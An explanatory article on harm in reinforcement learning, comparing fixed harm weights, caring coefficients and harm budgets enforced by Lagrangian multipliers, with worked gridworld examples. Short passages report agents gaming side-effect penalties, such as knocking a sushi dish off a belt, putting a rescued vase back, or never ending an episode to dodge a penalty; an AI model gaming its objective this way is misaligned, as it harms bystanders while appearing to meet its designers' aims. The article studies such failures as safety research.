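# Harm budgets and learned multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning, compared with a fixed weight on harm

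## How an agent's task can conflict with the welfare of bystanders

A delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a row of front doors. Its makers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. The robot receives −1 for every step it takes, so the quickest route earns the highest total. That route crosses the garden of someone who ordered nothing. With enough practice, the robot will cross the garden on every trip, which makes deliveries faster but harms the garden's owner.

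The garden example comes from *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), which sets it in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. The agent loses 1 for each step, and the garden's owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. Real cases tend to be milder. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows a passing runner's video of several robots from the company Coco blocking a pavement. The jam may have had nothing to do with how the robots were trained, but the people it inconvenienced were, like the garden's owner, outside the transaction.

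### Policy, reward and return

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each moment the world is in some state $s$, which covers everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, whether it still holds the parcel, and the condition of the garden. The agent takes an action $a$, such as moving one square north. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$.

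A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The rule may be random, so a robot that crosses the garden with probability 1/4 on each trip is following a single policy.

One run of the task is an episode, and the return is the total reward that the policy collects in it. Gates turn out to be locked and wheels slip, so the same policy can collect different totals on different days. The quantity to maximise is therefore an expectation, the average over all the ways an episode could go, with each one weighted by its probability:

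$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes discounting. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls this average the return, as does much of the field.

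Suppose the robot's route through the garden takes 10 steps and the route around it takes 14. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the returns are −10 and −14, so the robot will learn to go through the garden.

### Why the robot ignores the garden

Neither of those figures depends on what happens to the flowers. The short route earns −10 whether the robot flattens every seedling or misses them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes this as indifference. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. The garden route saves four steps, but the robot would take it even if it saved only one.

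A designer can subtract reward for damage to gardens, flower pots or wet cement, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can always list every possible disruption in advance. They also expect the unlisted disruptions to be bad on average, because the present state of the world already reflects much of what people want. Their underlying concern is harm to other people's interests, and they treat side effects as a proxy for it, so they see no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

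### A second number for harm

A harm cost, $c(s,a)$, is a number that scores the harm an action does to others, and designers keep it apart from the task reward. In the example, walking through the garden scores 20 and everything else scores 0. Harm cost adds up over an episode in the same way as reward, and its expected total is the policy's expected harm:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

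A robot that always takes the shortcut has an expected harm of 20. If it takes the shortcut on one trip in four, its expected harm is 5.

Technical papers use "cost" for anything a designer wants to limit, including energy use and strain on the robot's motors. Harm cost covers only what happens to other people.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues for measuring harm separately from task reward, partly because the harm measure should carry over between tasks. A reward for assembling one kind of widget may be useless for the next kind, while a cost for hitting a human applies whatever the robot is building. The paper also considers the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent, so the separation may only move the difficulty elsewhere. It answers that designers can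 learn cost functions from human data with the same techniques they already use for rewards. That helps but doesn't remove the objection, which applies to any method that relies on a harm score.

### Harm compared with what?

A harm score measures how much worse off someone is than in some other situation, called the baseline, and choosing that baseline is harder than it looks. Saying that the owner lost 20, for example, means that the owner is 20 worse off than in the baseline.

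The simplest baseline is the starting state, which means penalizing the agent for changes to the world since it began. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalized even though it did nothing. The agent therefore learns to avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

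Comparing the outcome with inaction, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, solves this problem but creates another. In another environment from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise version, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing on that one step, and projects both forward to catch delayed damage. Doing nothing can also be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

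Both baselines compare states of the world. A different approach starts from a particular person and asks how well off that person would have been if the agent had acted otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. In simplified form it is

$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}\right]$$

where $U$ measures how well off the person is, and the default is an action chosen for comparison. The maximum with zero stops cases where the person gains from cancelling cases where the person loses.

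A medical example shows why harm should be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so survival alone doesn't distinguish them. Compared with no treatment, however, the first does no harm, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly defines an AI's expected harm relative to a baseline decision.

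The formula measures harm relative to a default but doesn't specify which default to use. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging what a drug does, and standard clinical practice for judging whether a doctor was negligent. If the delivery robot's default is staying at the depot, the harm of a crossing is 20. If the default is what the human courier it replaced would have done, and that courier always cut through the garden too, the harm is 0.

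In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) likewise argue that harm depends on what people normally expect. If a customer doesn't tip, a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, has been harmed. A waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip has not, although the causal facts are identical. They also object to measuring harm against a default *action*. A doctor who follows the guidelines may set off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Because the doctor took the default action, the harm would count as zero, which seems plainly wrong. Their own definition uses a default level of welfare instead, and they accept that reasonable people will disagree about the level. An algorithm can't settle that disagreement, so somebody has to decide what level of welfare the bystander was entitled to expect.

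### A weight or a budget

Once there is a return and an expected harm, there are two standard ways to combine them. One is to fix a harm weight $w$ before training and subtract:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi)$$

The other is to fix a harm budget $d$, the largest expected harm allowed, and maximise the return within it:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

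Amodei and colleagues floated both in a single sentence in 2016, suggesting either a preference for low-impact ways of doing the task or a limited "budget" of impact. The side-effect penalty of Krakovna and colleagues takes the weighted form. (Some researchers add other people's welfare to the reward instead of subtracting harm, and call the weights "caring coefficients".)

The budget version is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is an MDP with one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and a limit $d_i$ on the expected total of each. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes the limits as restricting the set of allowable policies, and the task is to find the policy with the highest return in that set. Like most work in the area, the paper cites Eitan Altman's 1999 treatment of the theory. Papers call $d_i$ a cost limit or a threshold, and Ray and colleagues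 state that a human picks it.

With the robot's numbers, the two methods give these results:

| Number the designer fixes | Best policy | Return | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.1$ | cross on every trip | −10 | 20 |
| $w = 0.5$ | always go round | −14 | 0 |
| $d = 20$ | cross on every trip | −10 | 20 |
| $d = 5$ | cross on one trip in four | −13 | 5 |
| $d = 0$ | always go round | −14 | 0 |

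The weighted robot changes its route at $w = 0.2$, where 20 units of harm exactly offset the four steps saved.

The baseline used to measure harm affects the two methods differently. Suppose designers measure harm from the starting state, and a neighbour's dog does 3 units of damage to the garden in every episode, whatever the robot does. This adds 3 to the measured harm of both routes. Under a fixed weight, each route's score falls by $3w$, so the better route stays better. Under a budget of 2, no policy qualifies, not even the one that goes round, and the designers must either raise the budget or find a baseline that excludes the dog's damage. A budget such as $d = 5$ therefore means little unless the baseline is also specified.

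### Three positions

Supporters of a fixed weight hold that designers should decide before training how much task reward offsets a unit of harm, and accept the amount of harm that results. Supporters of a budget want designers to decide how much expected harm is tolerable and let training find the weight that enforces it, usually with the Lagrangian method. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the contrast with a self-driving car, whose designer can either fix the penalty for each collision in advance or choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the penalty until the car meets it. Others argue that a cap on average harm is too weak and that limits should apply within each episode, at each state or for each person. One reason, given in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026), is that harmless runs can offset very harmful ones in the average, keeping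 the agent within budget.

Part of the dispute is mathematical. If every budget corresponds to some weight, the first two camps may disagree only about which of the two to specify. The $d = 5$ row suggests that the match is not perfect, because neither weight in the table produces its policy. Other parts of the dispute require experiments. An agent that has to discover its weight does some harm while it is learning, and the weight may swing up and down before settling, or may never settle. Results from simulated robots may not carry over to language models, where the harm cost is itself a learned guess about what people would object to.

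The company would also have to defend the number to the people it affects. With a weight of $w = 0.1$, it would have to tell the garden's owner that each unit of damage counts for a tenth of a step, and with a harm budget of $d = 5$, that the robot will cross the garden on about one trip in four.

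## The case for a fixed weight on harm

A weight of $w = 0.1$ gives the garden little protection, but its owner can see what the weight implies. Crossing does 20 units of damage, so the robot will cross for any shortcut that saves more than two steps and go around for any that saves fewer. The owner can object that two steps is far too low a threshold, propose a better figure, and work out what that figure would mean for the next garden. Supporters of a fixed weight want people to have this argument before training, over a number that everyone can see.

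A fixed weight also penalizes harm from the first unit. Suppose the shortcut saved only one step. At $w = 0.1$ the robot would go round, since crossing would lower its score by 2 for the harm and raise it by only 1 for the saved step. Under a budget of $d = 5$ it would still cross on one trip in four, because harm within the budget doesn't lower its score and crossing that often saves an average of a quarter of a step per trip. Any positive weight also rules out pointless damage. If two routes take equally long and only one runs through the garden, the route that avoids the garden scores $20w$ higher, while a budget of 20 allows the robot to take either.

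Subtracting the weighted harm $w\,c(s,a)$ from the reward $r(s,a)$ leaves one number per step, so the problem is an ordinary MDP and any MDP algorithm applies unchanged. A finite, discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state, so nobody has to explain to a robot's owner why it chose an action at random.

Krakovna and colleagues add an argument from flexibility. Their side-effect penalty gives the agent a total reward of

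$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $d$ (here a distance, not a budget) measures how far the world has moved from the baseline state $s'$, and the scaling parameter $\beta$ converts that distance into reward. They compare a robot whose shortest path runs through a vase with a robot whose job is to make an omelette. Both break something for good. A flat rule against irreversible changes saves the vase and forbids the omelette, whatever the omelette is worth. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few steps gained by walking into the vase and falls short of the reward for the omelette. The argument works best against outright prohibitions. A budget could allow three broken eggs, although someone would have to raise it for a bigger omelette, whereas $\beta$ could stay where it was.

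### Caring coefficients

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who devised the garden example, reward an agent for how well others do. In their basic setting the agent finishes its task and stops, and others then act in whatever state it has left behind. Its reward becomes

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

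Here $r_1$ is the task reward, a terminal state is one where the agent's episode ends, and the value function $V(s')$ gives the return that someone else can expect when starting from $s'$. The agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so the formula averages over several possible value functions, each with probability $P(V)$. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own task and other people's prospects, respectively. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent ignores everyone else. Doubling both coefficients doesn't change which policy is best, so only their ratio matters.

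This reward pays the agent for helping as well as charging it for harm. Another version counts only losses. It replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for leaving someone worse off than at the start and gains nothing for leaving them better off. A line of algebra connects this version to the harm weight:

$$\alpha_2 \min(V(s'), V(s_0)) = \alpha_2 V(s_0) - \alpha_2 \max(0,\; V(s_0) - V(s'))$$

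The first term on the right is the same whatever the agent does. Without discounting, and with $\alpha_1 = 1$, the agent therefore maximises its task reward minus $\alpha_2$ times the loss to others, so $\alpha_2$ is the harm weight $w$.

The choice of version can change behaviour. In one gridworld, six agents each want to play with a doll, and the first has to leave it somewhere for the rest. Under the averaging reward, it puts the doll close to most of them. Under the losses-only reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. The losses-only reward still lets an agent harm someone and then do them just enough good to cancel the harm, and its starting-state baseline brings back the sushi belt problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also penalises only negative changes, but measures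 them against the stepwise inaction baseline.

A designer can also give each affected party $i$ a separate coefficient $\alpha_i$. In the garden example, an agent with a coefficient of 0 for the owner walks through the flowers, and with a coefficient of 1 it walks around them. At 10 it builds a fence, which reduces its own reward by 50. The fence also keeps a third agent out of the garden, so that agent has to take the long way. Because the fence saves the owner 20, it can't be worth building unless the coefficient exceeds 2.5. A later restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), suggests giving larger coefficients to whoever has the lowest expected return. Separate coefficients would also let a designer count some people for less, or give someone a negative coefficient and train the agent to hurt them.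 Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge both dangers.

The two-stage reward has a fault of its own, because it penalizes harm only when the agent stops. An agent facing a large penalty may do better by never stopping. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is sure to finish, because going on forever then gives an infinitely negative total reward. The incentive can remain outside those conditions.

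Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues published a later version of the 2021 preprint at the AAMAS conference in 2022, with the new subtitle *Avoiding Negative Side Effects in Reinforcement Learning*. It adds four tests in a shared kitchen, all with both coefficients set to 1. In one test, cooking leaves traces of peanut and the next cook has an allergy. The agent took two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook lost nothing. An agent that modeled the next cook as itself took one step to clean, which left the allergic cook unable to use the kitchen. Across the four tests, the first agent spent one or two extra steps and never left the next cook worse off. The same coefficients worked in all four tests, although the tests are tiny.

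### Two agents and one key

The preprint includes an experiment, left out of the published version, that is small enough to check by hand. Two agents enter a gridworld workshop through the same door. Each must collect wood and a hammer, make a box in the factory and leave by the far door, losing 1 point of reward per step. The factory requires a key, and there is only one. An agent can put it down in only two places, one near the entrance and one near the exit.

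The second agent doesn't learn. It follows a fixed routine, taking the key if it is there, then the hammer, then the wood. If the key is missing once it has the rest, it goes to the storage spot near the exit and waits. After making its box it leaves the key at that spot. Because the two act at the same time, the first agent receives a share of the other's reward at every step:

$$r_{\text{sim}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \alpha_2 r_2$$

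Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues set $\alpha_1 = 1$, trained the first agent at three values of $\alpha_2$, and found three behaviours.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | Its return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 \le \alpha_2 < 1/90$ | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| $1/90 < \alpha_2 < 1$ | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
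| $\alpha_2 > 1$ | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The −123 includes a penalty of 100, because without the key the second agent never makes its box.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues worked out the two switching points by hand, and anyone can repeat the calculation from the returns. The first agent's score for each behaviour is its own return plus $\alpha_2$ times the other's:

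- keep the key: $-24 - 123\alpha_2$
- return it: $-25 - 33\alpha_2$
- wait: $-33 - 25\alpha_2$

Returning beats keeping when $-25 - 33\alpha_2 > -24 - 123\alpha_2$, which simplifies to $\alpha_2 > 1/90$. Waiting beats returning when $-33 - 25\alpha_2 > -25 - 33\alpha_2$, which simplifies to $\alpha_2 > 1$. Keeping and waiting tie at $\alpha_2 = 9/98$, about 0.09, but returning is better than both at that value. So each threshold for switching is what the first agent gives up divided by what the second gains, which is 1 step for 90 units of reward at the first threshold and 8 steps for 8 units at the second.

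The agent behaves the same way for any coefficient $\alpha_2$ between 1/90 and 1, so a designer doesn't need to choose between 0.05 and 0.5, at least in this workshop. Above 1, the agent gives up eight steps to save the other agent eight, and the total stays at −58. A cap on the second agent's losses would introduce mixtures of the three behaviours, which a fixed $\alpha_2$ never requires.

In another version of the workshop, where the agents act one after the other, high coefficients reduced the combined return. The first agent lost 12 by leaving extra wood at the factory, and the second agent gained less than that. At $\alpha_2 = 1$ the agent already maximises the sum of the two returns, so no other value can improve on it. The result was therefore inevitable, though Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues present it as interesting.

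Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues once call $\alpha_2$ a "budget" because it sets how much the agent will give up for others, and Alamdari and colleagues repeat the remark in 2024. The word is misleading next to a harm budget, because $\alpha_2$ limits the agent's sacrifice but puts no limit on harm. In their example, the agent can leave the key to a mail room in any of three places. At $\alpha_2 = 1$ it picks the nearest, which two of the five other agents can reach. At 5 it picks one that four can reach, and at 25 it picks the common area, which all five can reach. With a weight of 25, raising the share of agents who can reach the key from four-fifths to everyone is worth $0.2 \times 25 = 5$ to the agent, so it will go at most five steps out of its way to do so. If the common area were six steps out of the way, the fifth agent would never get its packages.

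Language models now face choices much like the one over the key. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave a model just enough time on a shared computing queue to finish its jobs by a deadline, then added a second model that could run nothing unless the first gave up some of its places. They tested five models in seven such settings, and the models' choices followed no stated exchange rate. Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when it had to give up less to do so, as an agent with a fixed weight would, but it also helped more when the recipient had more parameters. Within a single setting, changing the recipient could change a model's rate of helpful behaviour by as much as 75 percentage points. The experiments show how arbitrary an undeclared trade-off can be, though they are weak evidence about harm to people because they measure behaviour towards other AI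 systems, whose welfare is itself in doubt. Separate written coefficients could encode the same favouritism, but people could then see it and object.

### Harm aversion

Richens and colleagues put a weight on harm to the very person the agent is serving, such as a patient. They define the harm-penalised utility

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

where $U$ and $h$ are the person's utility and harm, measured as before, and $\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. (This $\lambda$ is a number fixed in advance, unlike the multiplier that training adjusts.) Harm counts even at $\lambda = 0$, because a patient who gets worse loses utility. The penalty comes on top of that. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility gained over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Maximising $V$ therefore means maximising

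$$\mathbb{E}[\text{benefit}] - (1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]$$

and an agent with $\lambda = 100$ needs 101 units of benefit to justify one unit of harm. A delivery robot with $w = 0$ ignores the garden completely, so a figure for $\lambda$ and a figure for $w$ don't mean the same thing.

The two treatments with equal survival rates score $0.8$ and $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the harmless one scores higher for any positive $\lambda$. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, for any $\lambda > 0$, an agent that maximises expected $V$ never picks an action when another offers at least as much utility for strictly less harm, because the other action would have a higher expected $V$.

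Their worked example uses trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. With $\lambda = 0$ the best dose is 19.3 mg a day, and with $\lambda = 100$ it is 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a small gain in benefit brings a large increase in harm. Lowering the dose can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by 2%, or halve the harm while reducing the effect by 0.2%. In a case like this, even a roughly chosen weight prevents most of the harm with little loss of benefit.

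Penalising harm also differs from penalising risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an expected return of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed \$10, or cancel it and hand back \$80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the \$10, and with enough risk aversion it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's variation as something it caused. An assistant that penalises harm either multiplies the investment by 20 or adds the \$10. From the figures given, it switches to the \$10 at a $\lambda$ of about 12.

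Any algorithm can optimise the weighted sum as an ordinary objective once somebody supplies the harm scores $h$. But to compute $h$, the agent needs a causal model of what would have happened under the default action, and records of actions and outcomes don't supply one. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on context, action and outcome will favour needless harm after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. A budget on the same $h$ would need the same causal model.

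### What the coefficient multiplies

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that suitable coefficients may be difficult to determine. In the shared key example, suppose someone records the second agent's rewards in tenths of a step, which makes every figure ten times larger. The thresholds fall to 1/900 and 1/10. An agent with $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, which used to return the key, now waits its turn, although nothing in the workshop has changed.

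The designers also chose the penalty of 100 for failing to make a box, and it matters just as much. If they had chosen 10, the second agent would get −33 whether the first agent kept the key or returned it, so no coefficient would make returning the key the best choice. The first agent would keep the key until $\alpha_2$ reached 9/8 and wait its turn at higher values. Bystanders therefore learn very little from a company that publishes its coefficient without its harm scores.

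*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) addresses the problem of scale by having a robot estimate another agent's prospects as if the two had swapped places, so both values are in the robot's own units. The robot then averages the two values, using a "selfishness" weight between 0 and 1. In one test, a robot and a human collect batteries, each worth a little less than the last. A weight of 0.5, which counts both equally, produced the most even split, while at 0.25 the robot got less than the human. The method depends on the two agents wanting similar things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, whereas a cat would not.

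In practice, researchers often find the weight, $\beta$, by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept whichever scored best on a measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designer really wanted. That is a fair way to compare penalties, but a company training a delivery robot has no such measure. Because they chose $\beta$ separately for each environment, it is also unclear whether one value would have worked in all of them.

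Sometimes no fixed weight works. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. An agent may alter the weather just by moving about, and a crude penalty treats this the same as causing a hurricane. Any weight large enough to prevent real damage then also stops the agent from acting. Much of the problem comes from counting every change, and a penalty limited to people's losses would avoid some of it. But even a penalty aimed at real harm can discourage useful activity. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that a harm penalty cut the harmful share of favours between language-model agents from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks with any favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. A designer who dislikes the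 balance has to change the weight and try again, and OpenAI's objections to fixed penalties start from the difficulty of choosing a good weight the first time.

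## The case for a harm budget with a learned multiplier

Suppose a self-driving car earns \$10 for every trip and pays a \$50 fine for every collision. If reckless driving allows eight more trips a day but causes one more collision, the car earns \$30 more a day by the end of it. A fine above \$80 would remove the incentive, but if the company doubled the pay per trip, the fine would have to exceed \$160. OpenAI described this problem in 2019, without these figures, and reported seeing it in agents trained without constraints.

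OpenAI argues that designers should choose an outcome, such as one collision in 10,000 trips, and let an algorithm find the penalty that produces it. If the reward per trip doubles, the algorithm doubles the penalty, and designers don't have to reconsider the collision rate.

Ray and colleagues, in the paper that accompanied OpenAI's announcement, make two objections to fixed penalties. One is that designers have no way to work out the right penalty from the level of safety they want and check it before training. They can only guess a fine, train the car, count the collisions and guess again. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. (The workshop with the shared key, where the thresholds take a few lines of algebra, is an exception.)

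Their other objection is that a penalty can lead to a safe policy in the end and still do nothing to limit crashes during training, which matters if agents learn on real roads. This is a fair point against a fixed weight, but a learned multiplier has the same weakness. It usually starts near zero, so the agent can do a lot of harm before the multiplier is large enough to restrain it. Ray and colleagues argue for stating safety requirements as limits, as safety engineers do when they identify hazards and keep a system away from them, but they don't commit to any one algorithm. Their paper also tests several ways to enforce the kind of "budget" that Amodei and colleagues had only mentioned in 2016.

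In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) add that the right penalty may change as the agent improves. Early in training the agent earns little reward, so a penalty large enough to restrain it later can keep it from learning anything else. They think it plausible that such an agent will soon settle on a poor policy that only avoids the penalty.

### Limits that people can read

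Hand-picked penalties get much harder to manage as the number of requirements grows. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their interest was in video game characters, and they wanted an agent to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They gave each requirement its own fixed penalty, tried seven sizes of each, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination.

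| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 7 | many |
| marker, lava | 49 | 2 |
| marker, lava, energy | 343 | 0 |

Trying every combination on a coarse grid is a crude search, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would help. With a finer grid, they might have found a combination that worked. But each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and a delivery company has to consider more than three kinds of bystander.

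Roy and colleagues prefer to state the percentages directly. They assign a cost of 1 to each step on which the agent shows the behaviour and 0 to every other step, so the average cost is the share of time the agent spends on it. A budget of 0.01 on lava means the agent may be in lava 1% of the time. Someone who has never trained an agent can understand that number and argue about it.

Budgets are harder to choose on other cost scales. Roy and colleagues describe researchers who first had to train an unconstrained agent to find out what costs were typical. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) sets each budget at half the cost that an unconstrained agent incurs. That is a reasonable way to compare algorithms but a poor way to decide how much harm is acceptable, because the budget is larger when the unconstrained agent is more destructive.

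Counting harmful events ignores how severe each one is. If every step in the garden counts as 1, crushing a seedling counts the same as flattening a rose bush. A designer who wants to distinguish them must go back to scoring damage or set a separate budget for each.

### Turning a budget into a weight

The shared key example shows how training uses a harm budget to set the weight on harm. Here, the harm cost is how much worse the other agent does than the −25 it gets when it uses the key first.

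| Behaviour | Return $J_r$ | Expected harm $J_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| keep the key | −24 | 98 |
| return it | −25 | 8 |
| wait | −33 | 0 |

The standard approach folds the limit $J_c(\pi) \le d$ into the objective, which gives a function called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of excess. The original problem is the same as

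$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\pi, \lambda)$$

This follows from choosing, for each policy, the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy is within the budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return. The policy with the highest worst-case $L$ is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the budget.

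The multiplier can't be negative because a budget is a ceiling. With a negative $\lambda$, the Lagrangian would penalize a policy for keeping harm below $d$. Allowing both signs would force the agent to do exactly $d$ units of harm.

Training works on the problem with the maximum and minimum swapped, $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, and alternates between two steps.

In the policy step, $\lambda$ stays fixed. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, so the agent maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$. This amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of

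$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

on each step, which is the fixed-weight objective with $w = \lambda$. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) calls it the "Lagrangian reward" and interprets the multiplier as a price.

In the multiplier step, the policy stays fixed. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c(\pi) - d)$, and the aim is to make $L$ smaller, so $\lambda$ moves in the opposite direction:

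$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive step size. The multiplier rises while harm is above the budget and falls while harm is below it, and the maximum with zero stops it from going negative.

Take a budget of $d = 8$, a step size of $\eta = 0.001$ and a starting multiplier of 0. At a price of zero, the agent keeps the key. Its harm of 98 exceeds the budget by 90, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.09. The agent's scores, leaving out the constant, are now:

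- keep the key: $-24 - 98 \times 0.09 = -32.82$
- return it: $-25 - 8 \times 0.09 = -25.72$
- wait: $-33$

The agent returns the key, its harm is exactly 8, and the multiplier stops changing. The designer did not need to know that the right weight was between 1/90 and 1.

This example settles in a single update because one of the three behaviours does exactly 8 units of harm, which is the budget. With a budget of 20, no behaviour would match it exactly, so $\lambda$ would keep rising and falling.

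Suppose somebody records the learning agent's reward in tenths of a step, so that its returns become −240, −250 and −330. The weight at which it starts returning the key rises from 1/90 to 1/9, so an agent with a fixed weight of 0.09 goes back to keeping the key. With the budget, another update raises $\lambda$ from 0.09 to 0.18, and the agent returns the key as before. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) state the general rule that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy within the budget unchanged and multiplies the optimal $\lambda$ by the same constant. They add that the step size must also change for training to follow the same course.

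A budget gives no such protection against changes to the harm scale. Recording the other agent's losses in tenths turns a loss of 8 into 80, so somebody has to multiply the budget by ten.

### What holds at the optimum

A policy $\pi^*$ and a multiplier $\lambda^*$ solve the problem if they satisfy three conditions:

- the policy is within budget, $J_c(\pi^*) \le d$, and $\lambda^* \ge 0$
- no policy has a higher value of $J_r(\pi) - \lambda^* J_c(\pi)$
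- $\lambda^*\,(J_c(\pi^*) - d) = 0$

The last condition is known as complementary slackness. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either the policy uses the whole budget or harm has a price of zero. For any other policy $\pi$ within the budget,

$$J_r(\pi) \;\le\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) \;\le\; J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi^*) - d\big) \;=\; J_r(\pi^*)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\pi$ is within budget, which makes the bracket zero or negative. The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*$ maximizes the penalized return when the multiplier is $\lambda^*$, and the equality follows from complementary slackness. So no policy within the budget has a higher return than $\pi^*$.

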